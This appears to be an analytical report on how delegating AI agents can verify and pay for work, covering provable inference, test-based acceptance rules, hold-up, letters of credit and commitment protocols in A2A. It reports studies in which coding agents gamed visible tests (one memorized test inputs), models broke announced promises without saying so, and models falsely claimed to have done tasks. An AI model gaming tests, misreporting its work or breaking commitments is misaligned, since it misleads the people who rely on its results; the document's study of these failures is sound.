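| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 s | Solberg |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 0.019 s | Xia and colleagues |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | One H100 | 0.009 s | Solberg |

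The hardware and security levels differ, so the table is better for comparing orders of magnitude than for ranking the systems. Proving still takes far longer than running the model. Solberg puts the overhead at 41 to 50 times for Sable, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times for FlashProve.

Both systems also require a version of the model that uses only integers, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original model at 86 percent of positions, so a provider that wants to prove its answers has to serve the altered model. Sable's proofs are about 135 MB each for 4,096 tokens, and they leak enough information that an observer could reconstruct the model after about 19,000 of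 them. FlashProve keeps the model secret and its proofs are only about 19 MB, but by default each proof checks a single token after a window of 1,024.

Some methods avoid most of this cost by checking less:

- In FlashProve-Next, Song leaves the provider's normal model unchanged and proves only random samples of the computation. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass.
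- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also uses samples. It commits to a whole run of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof.
- *TOPLOC* stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values, at 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. It detected every changed model, prompt and precision in its tests. However, the verifier needs its own copy of the model, which a delegator won't have if the delegatee's model is proprietary.

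A delegator might want a proof of this kind to catch an operator that has secretly switched to a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives this as a main purpose of FlashProve. The provider commits to one model and then proves that each response came from it. Suppose Parser Builder's model processed 2 million tokens while building the parser. At Sable's price, proving all of them would cost about 31 dollars, most of the 40-dollar profit. The proof would show the delegator which model built the parser, but not whether the parser can read an invoice.

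### Repeated execution and verification games

The simplest way to check a computation is to run it again. Running the same parser on the same 200 invoices should give the same score, so a second run, for another 4 dollars, would expose a false one. Rerunning the agent that wrote the parser would cost about 60 dollars and would almost certainly produce a different parser, which couldn't be used to check the first.

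TrueBit, a protocol that Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed in 2017, reduces the work needed to settle a disagreement about a large computation. A solver posts a result and a deposit, and anyone who gets a different result can challenge it. The two sides then compare their computations at the halfway point. If they agree there, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving until they reach a single step, which takes about 40 rounds for a computation with a trillion steps. A program on a blockchain then carries out that step to see who is right.

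Catching a wrong result requires at least one honest checker, and checking costs money. If solvers never cheat, checkers earn nothing and will stop checking, and cheating then becomes profitable. TrueBit therefore makes solvers submit wrong results from time to time and pays a large reward to whoever catches these errors.

Tomašev and colleagues propose verification games for work that a language model has to judge, with the reward going to the agents that give the majority answer. This guarantee is weaker than TrueBit's, where one honest checker can defeat any number of liars because the disputed step has a definite answer. Whether a manual is clear is a matter of judgment, and several similar models may outvote the one grader that noticed a real problem. The reward also gives agents a reason to guess what the others will say instead of reading the manual carefully.

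### A correct run of the wrong program

Hardware attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and TrueBit all establish that a particular program ran properly, but not that it was the right program for the job. If a language model writes a parser that confuses the invoice date with the due date, a proof of the model's output is still valid. Solberg estimates the chance of Sable accepting a false proof at about 2^−103, or one in 10^31, but this estimate doesn't cover the chance that the parser is bad.

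The inputs can also be wrong. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that outside tools' outputs are true. If Parser Builder's agent looks up a supplier's invoice format and the search returns an outdated one, a proof can still confirm that the model processed that format faithfully.

If a delegator orders a run of a published model over a million documents, a proof that the model ran on those documents covers nearly the whole job. For most other jobs, it makes more sense to prove that the result passes the acceptance test than to prove how the work was done. Parser Builder could send the hash of its finished parser, receive the 200 invoices and their answers, and return a proof that a parser with that hash got at least 196 right. Because it committed to the parser before it saw the invoices, it can't adapt the parser to them. The delegator learns the result before it receives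 the parser, so it can't test the parser and then keep it without paying. The delegator has to reveal the invoices to Parser Builder unless the test runs in a TEE.

Even a proven test score is weak evidence if the test is poor. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of flawed deliveries that look fine to a non-expert client, such as working code that breaks something else, or a report full of charts but based on an unsuitable analysis.

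### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues recommend contract-first decomposition, in which the delegator keeps splitting any part of a task whose outcome is too subjective, expensive or complicated to verify. The delegator stops when every part can be checked with an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

This works well for some of the manual. The delegator can separate out the installation steps and give them to a fresh agent that has only the manual and the parser. If the agent can install the parser and process ten invoices, the instructions are usable. A program can run every example in the manual and compare the results with those printed there. A grader or a person then has to judge only the rest, mainly whether the text is clear and pleasant to read.

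A delegated task can fail as a whole even when each part passes its own test. Suppose a delegator splits an invoice parser into three programs, for the supplier, the date and the amount, and tests each on 200 invoices, requiring at least 196 correct results. If each program is right 98.3 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on only 95 percent of invoices. The complete parser would pass the same test about 3 percent of the time, but the three programs would all pass their separate tests about 41 percent of the time, because each test allows four errors.

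Parts can also fail to fit together. The date program might return "03/04/2026" for 3 April, and the delegator's accounting software might read it as 4 March. Both programs meet their specifications if neither specification mentions the order of day and month. The chapters of a manual may also each be clear but use different names for the same setting.

Splitting a job into separately tested parts also gives good work more chances to fail. If good work passes each test 95 percent of the time, a ten-part job passes all ten tests only about 60 percent of the time. Each test also costs money.

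Contract-first decomposition is most reliable when correct parts guarantee a correct whole, as with the steps of a mathematical proof. For most other work, the delegator should keep at least one test of the finished product under realistic conditions. Some aspects of quality can't be defined precisely however the task is divided, and Tomašev and colleagues would leave disputes about them to a panel of experts or agents.

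### Matching the evidence to the job

Wang and colleagues propose three tiers of verification based on a task's risk, which the delegating agent and the agent doing the task agree on in advance. For low-risk tasks, the delegator relies on the other agent's past record, perhaps with a signed receipt. For medium-risk tasks, it gives the agent small trial tasks first. For high-risk tasks, such as those involving private data or irreversible effects, it requires hardware attestation and a log of the tools used.

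A simulation tested part of this approach with agents that had to generate a poster and publish it. When a fifth of the agents were fake, a delegator that took the top search result succeeded about 2 percent of the time. It succeeded about 66 percent of the time when it used trial tasks for the poster, a fallback to other agents and signed evidence for the publishing step. The simulation represented how well an agent appeared to fit the task as a single number, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real agents.

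Tomašev and colleagues favour offering both a cheap level of service and a high-assurance one, but they worry that poorer users will get unverified work and that agents competing on price will skip safety checks. They want a guaranteed minimum level of assurance for everyone and compulsory checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions.

Risk alone is a poor guide to choosing evidence, though. A manual for a high-risk system needs a better reader, but an attestation of the hardware that produced it adds very little. The delegator should first ask what could be wrong with the result, then pick the cheapest check that would reveal it. For the invoice parser, that means the 4-dollar test on invoices from many suppliers, an agent that follows the manual, and a model grader with a four-out-of-five rule. Hardware attestation is worthwhile if Parser Builder refuses to hand over the parser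 before payment, or if the delegator wants confidential invoices processed on Parser Builder's servers.

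## Can a delegator bind itself to accept specified evidence, and should it?

The delegator and Parser Builder may agree that 196 correct invoices out of 200 is a fair test and still disagree about what a pass obliges the delegator to do. A verification commitment settles this before the work starts. Leaving the manual aside for now, the delegator could promise to pay 100 dollars if Parser Builder delivers a parser by Friday and the agreed test program finds that it reads at least 196 of the 200 invoices correctly, whatever else the delegator thinks of the parser. In return, Parser Builder would promise to deliver a parser and submit it to that test. If the delegator could withhold payment for other reasons, it would have promised very little, since it could always find something to dislike.

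### Promises and announcements

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of chat assistants, uses a standard way of representing such a promise in computer science. A debtor owes a creditor some action once a condition holds. Here the delegator is the debtor, Parser Builder is the creditor, the action is the payment, and the condition is the test result. Only the creditor, or someone authorized by the creditor or an agreed policy, can release the debtor, so the delegator can't cancel the promise by changing its mind.

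A delegator does not bind itself by announcing "we normally pay for parsers that get 196 right", because it can break its word without penalty. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, treat them in six games. In one game, players announce how many tokens they will put into a shared pot and then choose in private. Across all six, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so. The researchers had assigned the announcements, and an agent may take the ones it chooses itself more seriously, but a delegatee about to spend 60 dollars shouldn't count on that.

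The condition for payment also has to be the evidence itself. In one version of the contract that Tomašev and colleagues describe, the payment goes through when the delegator or an authorized third party signs a message of approval. If the delegator is the one who signs, it has promised only to pay if it approves, which barely binds it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes payment depend on the evidence instead. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The agency gets 300 euros when its agent proves from the records that it has done both, without needing the family's approval.

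### The hold-up problem

Before work starts, Parser Builder can walk away at no cost. Suppose it then spends 60 dollars on a parser made for one customer's invoices, and the delegator offers 20 dollars instead of 100. If nobody else wants the parser, Parser Builder loses 40 dollars by accepting and 60 by refusing, so it accepts. Economists call this hold-up, where one party invests in a deal and the other uses that investment to renegotiate the terms.

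A delegatee that sees this coming turns the job down, and the two sides lose their joint gain of 116 dollars.

Hold-up doesn't always prevent a deal. If Parser Builder keeps the parser until it is paid, it can bargain, and the two might split the parser's 180-dollar value equally. The job is still worth doing at 90 dollars, because Parser Builder needs only a third of the value to cover its costs. But it would have less reason to improve the parser. If another 10 dollars of work would raise the value by 16 dollars, Parser Builder would get only 8 of them, so it wouldn't do the work. This example, however, assumes that the delegator already has the files and can use them without paying, which leaves Parser Builder with nothing to bargain with.

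A binding acceptance rule prevents renegotiation. With a 95 percent chance of passing the test, Parser Builder can expect a profit of about 35 dollars, and the delegator can expect 0.95 × 80 − 4, or 72 dollars. By giving up the chance to pay less later, the delegator gets a parser it would otherwise not get.

### Which bidders the rule attracts

A binding rule also affects who bids. Suppose a weak delegatee spends 10 dollars to produce a parser that is 95 percent accurate, which is worthless to the delegator. The parser passes the 200-invoice test less than 3 percent of the time, so the delegatee can expect to earn under 3 dollars and lose about 7 overall. If it knows how weak it is, it will not bid, and the delegator does not have to investigate it.

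This works only if the test is good. The table shows each delegatee's expected profit when the delegator binds itself to pay 100 dollars for a pass. The last row assumes that a parser fails on whole layouts rather than on scattered invoices.

| Test | Good delegatee: spends 60, 99% accurate | Weak delegatee: spends 10, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 196 of 200 invoices, independent errors | 35 | −7 |
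| 49 of 50 invoices, independent errors | 31 | 18 |
| 196 of 200 invoices from only ten suppliers | 30 | 50 |

With 50 invoices, the weak delegatee has good reason to bid. If the invoices come from only ten suppliers, it makes more money than the skilled one, and even a skilled delegatee would do better to spend less on the work and hope to pass. A delegator that binds itself to a poor test is therefore worse off than with no rule, because the test attracts the bidders it was meant to keep out.

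Leaving payment to the delegator's discretion has the opposite problem. If bidders expect the delegator to pay for only half of the submissions that pass, the good delegatee expects to lose about 13 dollars and leaves. A bidder that submits an old parser at no expense risks nothing, so it stays. The binding rule doesn't drive that bidder away either, and each attempt costs the delegator 4 dollars in testing. A 5-dollar deposit, forfeited on failure, would make submitting the old parser unprofitable and cost the good delegatee only about 26 cents on average.

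### When commitment adds nothing

Several of economists' best-known results on how people use evidence to persuade others seem to suggest that a delegator doesn't need to bind itself.

The earliest result is about disclosure. Suppose every parser seller has a proven accuracy figure, and buyers know this. The seller with the best figure publishes it, because silence would make it look average. The best of the remaining sellers then has the same reason to publish, and so on, until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by publishing. Buyers therefore learn every seller's accuracy without committing to anything. Grossman and Milgrom each showed this in 1981. Hart, Kremer and Perry stress in *Evidence Games* (2016) that the result depends on everyone knowing that the seller is fully informed. If a silent seller might have no figure, sellers with bad figures can stay silent and be mistaken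 for those with none.

Hart and colleagues show that commitment may not help even then. In their example, a dean sets a professor's salary and wants it to match the professor's value. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Professors with good evidence show it and get 90. The others show nothing, and the dean pays them their average value, 50.

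The dean gains nothing by promising salaries in advance, because the best policy the dean can commit to is the one the dean would have followed anyway. To get professors with bad evidence to reveal it, the dean would have to pay them at least as much as those who show nothing, but the only reason to identify them is to pay them less. This result holds when the evidence is genuine, professors can show all or part of it, every professor wants as much money as possible, and professors lean slightly toward telling the whole truth when doing so doesn't lower their salary.

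Two papers by Glazer and Rubinstein reach similar conclusions when evidence is limited. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) considers an employer who wants to know whether a worker did well in two earlier jobs but has time to call only one of the former employers. Often the best rule is to ask the worker about both jobs and then call one of the former employers at random. A worker who lies about one job gets caught half the time. The paper also shows that the listener, here the employer, never has to be wrong more than a third of the time. If a fraction δ of requests deserve a yes, refusing everyone is wrong with probability δ, and checking at random is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these is never above one third.

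In Glazer and Rubinstein's *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), the speaker chooses which evidence to show. Suppose a list has five facts, each equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, and the listener wants to say yes only if at least three are favorable, but the speaker can show only two. If the listener accepts any two favorable facts, it is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. If it requires the two to be neighbors on the list, such as the second and third, it is wrong in only 5. The speaker has to know the rule, but the listener can announce it without being bound by it, because in both papers the listener has no reason to depart from the best rule once speakers respond to it.

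Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend this to several competitors, such as departments that all want the one new post a dean can give out. They conclude that the dean gains nothing by committing to a selection rule. Their main example rules out payments, and each department's private information is independent of the others'. This is fairly close to the delegator's choice among five bidders at a fixed price of 100 dollars. The delegator can look at the benchmark results and pick the bidder that seems best, without binding itself to a selection formula beforehand.

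In an experiment by Osun and Ozbay, also titled *Evidence Games*, commitment did change the outcome, unlike in these models. It raised the rewards of the people with evidence and helped the people paying them judge more accurately. Osun and Ozbay's explanation is that some people are averse to lying and reveal bad evidence even when it costs them money, which a reward scheme fixed in advance can exploit. It isn't safe to assume that an agent competing for work has the same aversion to lying.

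### Why paying for future work is different

In all of these models, the facts already exist when the parties meet. The professor's papers have been accepted or rejected, and no salary policy will change that. But Parser Builder hasn't written the parser yet, and will write it only if it expects to be paid.

The two buyers also want different things. The dean wants to pay professors what they are worth, so good evidence that a professor is worth 90 is enough to raise a salary of 50. Commitment adds nothing to that decision because the dean already wants to act on the evidence. Once the delegator has the files, it would rather pay nothing than the right price. Even perfect evidence that the parser works doesn't change that, because ignoring the evidence saves the delegator 100 dollars.

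*Testing under Information Manipulation* (Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, 2021) models a situation closer to delegation, because candidates can influence their own test results. An airline manager tests pilots who want a job, and both fit and unfit pilots can make a hidden effort to score better. Commitment helps here because the best standard to commit to differs from the one the manager would choose after seeing the scores. When the main problem is unfit pilots faking their results, the standard should be stricter than usual if most candidates are unfit, and more lenient if most are fit. Leniency can help because raising a low standard would make unfit pilots work harder at faking.

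The manager will later meet a candidate who barely passed and whom the manager would rather reject. If the manager rejects that candidate, future candidates will prepare for the standard they expect instead of the one announced. A delegator that has committed to accepting parsers that score at least 196 out of 200 faces the same choice when a parser scores exactly 196 but still looks bad.

### The case against binding

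The most serious objection is that a delegatee will build whatever passes the test. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked features one at a time. A second, hidden set combined those features the way a real user would. Every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but often much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Instead of a real compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line program that had memorized the test inputs.

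Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. An agent whose features don't work together may just have failed at a hard job. But a delegator that has to pay for a pass must pay in either case. If Parser Builder had the 200 invoices in advance, it could spend 10 dollars on a program that looks up the right answers and make a profit of 90 dollars.

Another objection is that nobody can write down everything that matters. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that legal contracts have this problem too, citing a 1988 analysis by Oliver Hart and John Moore. A parser might read 197 invoices correctly but take ten minutes on each one, and the agreement may not mention speed. Or the delegator's largest supplier might change its invoice format halfway through the job. Strict enforcement makes this worse because, as Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, it can't repair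 an agreement whose terms are wrong.

Some defects also appear late. The parser may work until the first credit note arrives in January, after Parser Builder has been paid. A fixed rule gives Parser Builder no reason to look for such defects, or to do anything else that doesn't improve its chance of passing.

All of this lowers the value of a binding rule, but the delegator can tolerate a good many bad purchases. Suppose a fraction b of the parsers that pass turn out to be worthless. The delegator still comes out ahead if

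0.95 × [180 × (1 − b) − 100] − 4 > 0,

which is true as long as b is below about 42 percent. If good delegatees won't work without a binding rule, the delegator should compare the rule's mistakes with getting no parser, not with the decisions it would make if it could judge each parser perfectly.

### Four ways to limit the damage

The delegator can keep the test invoices secret, sharing only their hash, until Parser Builder has delivered. SpecBench suggests choosing invoices that combine difficulties, such as a scanned page with a discount and two currencies. Checking a random selection of cases also works because, as Glazer and Rubinstein explain, a delegatee that doesn't know what the delegator will check has to get everything right.

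Because the test is secret, the delegator could fill it with unreadable invoices from the start, and the hash wouldn't reveal this to Parser Builder. The delegator can reassure Parser Builder by hashing each invoice in a pool of 1,000 and showing it 50 of them, picked at random, before it accepts the job. To pick them fairly, each side sends the hash of a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the selection. If a tenth of the pool were unreadable, the chance that all 50 were readable would be only about 1 in 200. After delivery, the two sides pick 200 of the remaining invoices in the same way for the test.

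The delegator could bind itself to only part of the price, paying 80 dollars on a pass and leaving the other 20 to its own discretion a month later. Even if Parser Builder expects never to receive the 20, it still makes 0.95 × 80 − 60, or 16 dollars. The delegator could leave up to about 36 dollars to its discretion before the expected binding payment no longer covered Parser Builder's costs.

**Warranties.** A rule for paying the last 20 dollars is still better than discretion, and real use is a good test. The delegator might owe the 20 dollars if the parser makes no more than ten errors on its first 500 real invoices. A 99 percent accurate parser would pass about 99 percent of the time, and a 95 percent accurate one almost never would. The delegator would have to send Parser Builder each misread invoice so that Parser Builder could check the reported errors.

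A warranty discourages shortcuts if the delegator is likely to notice them before it expires. Suppose Parser Builder could save 15 dollars by ignoring credit notes, which are missing from the test. It has a 95 percent chance of passing, so the 20 dollars have an expected value of 19 dollars when it decides. Ignoring credit notes is therefore profitable unless the delegator has at least a 79 percent chance of noticing the problem within the month. If credit notes arrive only in January, the warranty would have to last longer.

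The delegator shouldn't have to pay if Parser Builder forged the test report or delivered a program that recognizes the test and behaves differently in real use. This fraud exception has to be narrow, because the hold-up problem returns if the delegator can refuse payment merely by saying it suspects fraud. The delegator should have to prove the fraud to a third party, and poor quality alone shouldn't count as fraud.

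These measures suit the parser better than the manual. For the manual, the two sides can fix a model and a prompt in advance and accept its verdict, as Ciliberto and colleagues do when a contract requires a judgment such as whether a hotel is good enough. They record the first verdict so that asking again returns the same answer, which protects both sides. A manual that deserves to pass gets four out of five criteria about 89 percent of the time. If the delegator could run the grader three times and use the worst result, that would fall to about 70 percent, and Parser Builder's expected profit on the whole job would drop from 24 dollars to about 6. When no fixed grader comes close to the delegator's taste, as with a logo, paying for the work in small stages is better than promising to accept the result.

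### Letters of credit

International trade has long used binding acceptance rules. A coffee exporter wants to be paid before it ships, but a foreign importer doesn't want to pay until the coffee is on its way. To solve this, the importer's bank issues a letter of credit, which is a promise to pay once the exporter presents specified documents. These usually include an invoice and a bill of lading, which is the carrier's receipt for the goods, and often a certificate from an independent inspector. Most banks follow UCP 600, a set of rules that the International Chamber of Commerce brought into force in 2007.

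Under these rules, the bank's promise to pay is independent of the sale. The bank checks only the documents, and if they are in order, it must pay even if the importer complains that the coffee beans are stale. The importer then has to pursue the exporter separately. Because the exporter has its money during the dispute, the importer loses most of its leverage.

In exchange, the documents must match the terms very closely. In a British case from 1927, a buyer of vanilla beans had asked for a certificate of quality from experts, in the plural. Because of an ambiguous telegraph code, the bank abroad paid against a certificate from one expert, and the seller turned out to have shipped mostly rubbish. The House of Lords ruled that the buyer didn't have to reimburse the bank. Lord Sumner said there was no room for documents that are "almost the same, or which will do just as well".

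Courts allow an exception for fraud. In a New York case from 1941, a seller filled crates with cow hair and rubbish and obtained documents describing the contents as bristles. The court let the buyer try to stop the payment, but said that a dispute over the quality of real bristles would not have excused the bank from paying.

The weak point is the paperwork. The introduction to UCP 600 mentions surveys in which banks rejected about 70 percent of documents on first presentation. Legal scholar Ronald Mann's 2000 study of 500 transactions found a similar rate, but the buyers almost always waived the errors and the sellers got paid. So the system works partly because buyers choose not to use their right to refuse. But a buyer that regrets the deal, perhaps because the price of coffee has dropped, can use a spelling mistake to demand a discount.

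Agents could avoid much of this, because a program can check a test report for missing fields before Parser Builder sends it. The acceptance rule should depend only on things that matter and have one right answer. For example, it should identify the parser by its hash, so that nobody can refuse it because the file is called `parser-v2.zip` instead of `parser.zip`. UCP 600 also has a rule worth copying, under which a bank loses the right to refuse documents unless it gives a single notice listing every fault within five banking days. A delegator that works in seconds could accept a much shorter deadline.

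Agents can't simply use letters of credit, since the bank's fees could easily exceed the price of a 100-dollar parser. They would need a cheaper intermediary than a bank, but one whose promise the delegator still can't withdraw.

### What can bind a software agent?

An agent's own promise is a weak substitute for a binding commitment, because its owner can give it new instructions, replace its model or turn it off. The agent may also drop the promise without its owner intervening.

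Wei and colleagues had assistants in a team chat promise one person something, such as booking a room once the agenda was final, and then had someone else tell them not to bother. Without a policy on who could cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise on a colleague's word in 89 percent of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 percent. When a manager sent the message, the rates were 97 and 100 percent. With a one-paragraph policy, both models usually checked with the person they had promised. Smaller models often carried out promises that the right person had already cancelled, which most models stopped doing when they kept a written record of open promises.

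Everyone in that experiment worked for the same company, but Parser Builder is an outsider, and the person who writes "don't pay them" may be the delegating agent's owner. It is not obvious that the agent should refuse that instruction. Owners need to be able to stop their agents, for example when somebody has tricked one into promising 10,000 dollars for a parser. Making agents more resistant to such instructions would protect delegatees but weaken owners' control.

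The agent may also be unable to keep its promise. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models requests such as "remind me tomorrow" without any tool for acting later. Four small open models made an impossible promise or falsely claimed to have done the task in 45.9 percent of responses, compared with 4.4 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. A delegating agent makes the same kind of promise if it agrees to pay on Friday but has no access to a payment account. Agents can also promise the same thing twice. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace, 170 completed sales under deadline pressure involved a seller failure that the benchmark tracks. In 161 of them, the seller had also promised the item to another buyer. A delegator could likewise promise its 100 dollars to two agents.

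In program equilibrium, a more ambitious idea from game theory, agents show each other their source code before they act. Parser Builder could then read the delegator's program and confirm that it pays whenever the test succeeds. But *Conditional Recall* points out that an owner may change the code after the inspection. If the delegator is a language model, inspection wouldn't confirm that it will pay even if the code stayed the same, because nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will respond to a disappointing parser.

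Binding the people and money behind the agent makes more sense. As Ciliberto and colleagues note, the law doesn't generally treat an agent as a person that can answer for a breach, but the firm that runs it may be liable. A signed commitment should therefore name the firm and show that the agent had authority to spend 100 dollars on its behalf. Ciliberto and colleagues would also place the payment with a separate program that both sides inspect before signing and that releases the money when the evidence arrives. The delegator's owner could still stop its agent from making new promises by rewriting its instructions or shutting it down, but it couldn't take back the 100 dollars that Parser Builder is already spending 60 to earn.

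## How could the agreement be written into existing protocols?

The delegator is ready to promise 100 dollars for a parser that reads at least 196 of the 200 invoices correctly, and Parser Builder wants that promise in a form a program can check. A2A has no message for such a promise. Researchers who study software agents worked out long ago what the message has to contain, so the main job is to fit it into existing protocols.

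### The parts of a commitment

The delegator's promise has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promised result. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019) call the condition the antecedent and the promised result the consequent. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, writes this as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The invoice agreement contains two of these:

- C(delegator, Parser Builder, a passing test report arrives by Friday, the delegator pays 100 dollars)
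- C(Parser Builder, delegator, the test invoices are ready, Parser Builder delivers a parser and submits it to the test by Friday)

These are practical commitments, as Singh uses the term in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, because they oblige an agent to bring something about. An agent making a dialectical commitment only takes a position on a fact. The claim "highly accurate" on Parser Builder's card is at most a dialectical commitment.

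Singh lists the operations that change a commitment. The main ones are:

- Create: the commitment comes into force, here when both sides agree.
- Detach: the antecedent comes true, so the debtor's duty is no longer conditional. Once the passing report arrives, the delegator simply owes 100 dollars.
- Discharge: the debtor does what it promised.
- Cancel: the debtor withdraws. In *Commitment Machines*, this usually creates a new commitment that compensates the creditor, such as a promise to pay for the work done so far.
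- Release: the creditor lets the debtor off.

Another agent's report that Parser Builder no longer wants the money doesn't release the delegator. Wei and colleagues treat such a message only as evidence of what the creditor may have done, and the right response is to ask the creditor.

*Tosca* (2017) uses a small language called Cupid that adds deadlines. Its example is a purchase, but the delegator's promise fits the same pattern. If one unit of time is a day and the two sides agree on Monday, it looks like this:

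```
commitment Payment delegator to parserBuilder
create agree
detach passingReport[, agree + 4]
discharge pay[, passingReport + 1]
```

If no passing report arrives by Friday, the commitment expires and the delegator owes nothing. If one does arrive and the delegator doesn't pay within a day, the delegator has violated the commitment. A program can determine which outcome occurred using only the messages.

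But the program needs the right messages. Suppose Parser Builder sends the report a minute before midnight on Friday and it arrives a minute after. Parser Builder concludes that the delegator owes it 100 dollars, and the delegator concludes that the deal has expired. *Tosca* mainly aims to prevent such disagreements by designing protocols for "commitment alignment", in which both agents, without a central record, draw compatible conclusions about what they owe.

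A commitment also leaves the parties more freedom than a fixed sequence of steps. Yolum and Singh argue in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* that protocols defined as sequences of actions are too rigid, and instead define them by the commitments that each message creates or changes. Parser Builder could then deliver early, or send the manual before the parser, without breaking the protocol. Commitments can therefore be added on top of A2A's task states without replacing them.

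### Commitments between language models

Formal commitments require precise statements, which language models don't always produce. In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models write commitments in a compact code that an ordinary program could check. They tested this with pairs of agents in Minecraft. In one task, agent A sees an order for a crafting table, but only agent B knows which of them is supposed to build it. A proposes steps for both agents, and B can accept, reject or counter the proposal.

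If the two sets of steps fit together, a program records two commitments. A owes B the wooden planks unconditionally, and B owes the finished table once it has received the planks. The program then checks the agents' inventories to see whether each has kept its promise. It stores the handover as an event, so A's promise still counts as kept after B has used up the planks. In the invoice agreement, a kept promise must also continue to count as kept, since the delegator could otherwise replace its test invoices later and argue that the parser no longer passes.

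Zhu and colleagues also check separately whether the agents kept their commitments and whether they completed the original task, because two agents can agree on the wrong task and still do everything they agreed to.

Small models trained for this system completed as many tasks as models that negotiated in ordinary language, and their median time to reach a commitment was 68 percent lower. Commitments that covered several steps raised success on unfamiliar types of task from 91.3 to 98.1 percent. The compact code produced most of the time saving, since sending the same fields as ordinary JSON took nearly as long as free conversation. The time saving matters much more in a game where agents must coordinate every few moments than for a parser, where one negotiation covers the whole job.

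*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to delegation, in which every proposal has a version number and a completion criterion. The delegatee has no obligation until it accepts a version, and changes take effect only when both sides agree on a new one. The delegatee submits its result with evidence, which the delegator checks against the criterion before closing the commitment. The system beat other ways of coordinating agents by up to 18.7 points on task performance.

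But the agents in both studies worked toward a shared goal, so none of them gained by breaking a promise. Nguyen and colleagues can let the delegator judge the evidence because it has no reason to lie about the result, but our delegator has many.

### The verification policy and the signed bid

Tomašev and colleagues sketch how A2A could handle agreements between strangers. They would add a verification policy to an A2A task to specify what evidence the delegator requires. Their example asks for a test log and a zero-knowledge proof. With only the test log, it would look like this:

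```json
"verification_policy": {
  "mode": "strict",
  "artifacts": [
    {
      "type": "unit_test_log",
      "validator": "(address of a test service)",
      "signature_required": true
    }
  ],
  "escrow_trigger": true
}
```

Before awarding the job, the delegator would broadcast a request for quotes. Interested agents would answer with signed bids that state their identity, estimated cost and time, privacy guarantee and an expiry date. Each bid would also include a bond, which in the example is 50 cents on an estimated cost of 5 dollars.

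The policy itself doesn't support Tomašev and colleagues' claims that it "forces the delegatee to simulate the verification step before accepting the task" and that an agent that can't produce the required proof must decline. The A2A specification advises software to ignore fields it doesn't recognize, so an agent that doesn't recognize verification policies would accept the task as usual. An agent that does recognize the policy could also accept the task and then deliver a parser without the proof.

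Such an agent might decline a job whose result it can't prove if it is paid only for valid evidence and loses its bond otherwise. But this works only if the agent knows it will fail. An agent can easily check whether it has software for making zero-knowledge proofs. It is much worse at predicting whether its parser will get 196 invoices right, since most models overestimate their own success.

It's also unclear how the policy would get into the task. In A2A, the delegatee's server creates the task object, and the delegator can't choose its identifier. The delegator would have to send the policy in a message and rely on the delegatee to copy it into the task.

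The draft binds the delegatee more clearly than the delegator. The delegatee signs its bid and puts up a bond, but the delegator signs no matching award. The policy has no pass mark, so a signed log that shows 120 correct invoices out of 200 is as valid as one that shows 197, and the delegator can decide afterwards what is good enough. Under the `escrow_trigger` field, evidence appears to release the payment, but the version of the contract described earlier requires a signed approval. The bid also doesn't refer to the policy, so the price isn't tied to a particular test.

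Tomašev and colleagues present these fields as illustrations rather than a finished design. Fixing the gaps takes more than one extra field.

### What A2A offers and what it lacks

A2A's extensions are the natural place for such an agreement. An agent lists each extension on its card with a web address that identifies it, a description, any settings, and whether clients must use it. A client activates an extension by naming it in the `A2A-Extensions` header of its request, and the agent's reply should list the extensions it has activated. Companies already use extensions to add what the core protocol lacks. For example, the communications company Twilio built one that advertises an agent's response time, according to Google's *A2A Extensions*.

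The "required" setting works in only one direction. Parser Builder can refuse clients that won't agree on an acceptance rule, but the delegator can only ask Parser Builder to agree on one. A2A's guide to extensions allows an agent to ignore a request for an extension it doesn't support.

A2A extensions can add new methods and attach their own data to messages and to artifacts, which are the files and other outputs that an agent delivers. They can't add fields to A2A's core objects or new values to its list of task states, so an extension can't create a state called "accepted". It has to use an existing state and add a note in the metadata. The guide gives the example of an agent in the "working" state with a note that it is generating an image.

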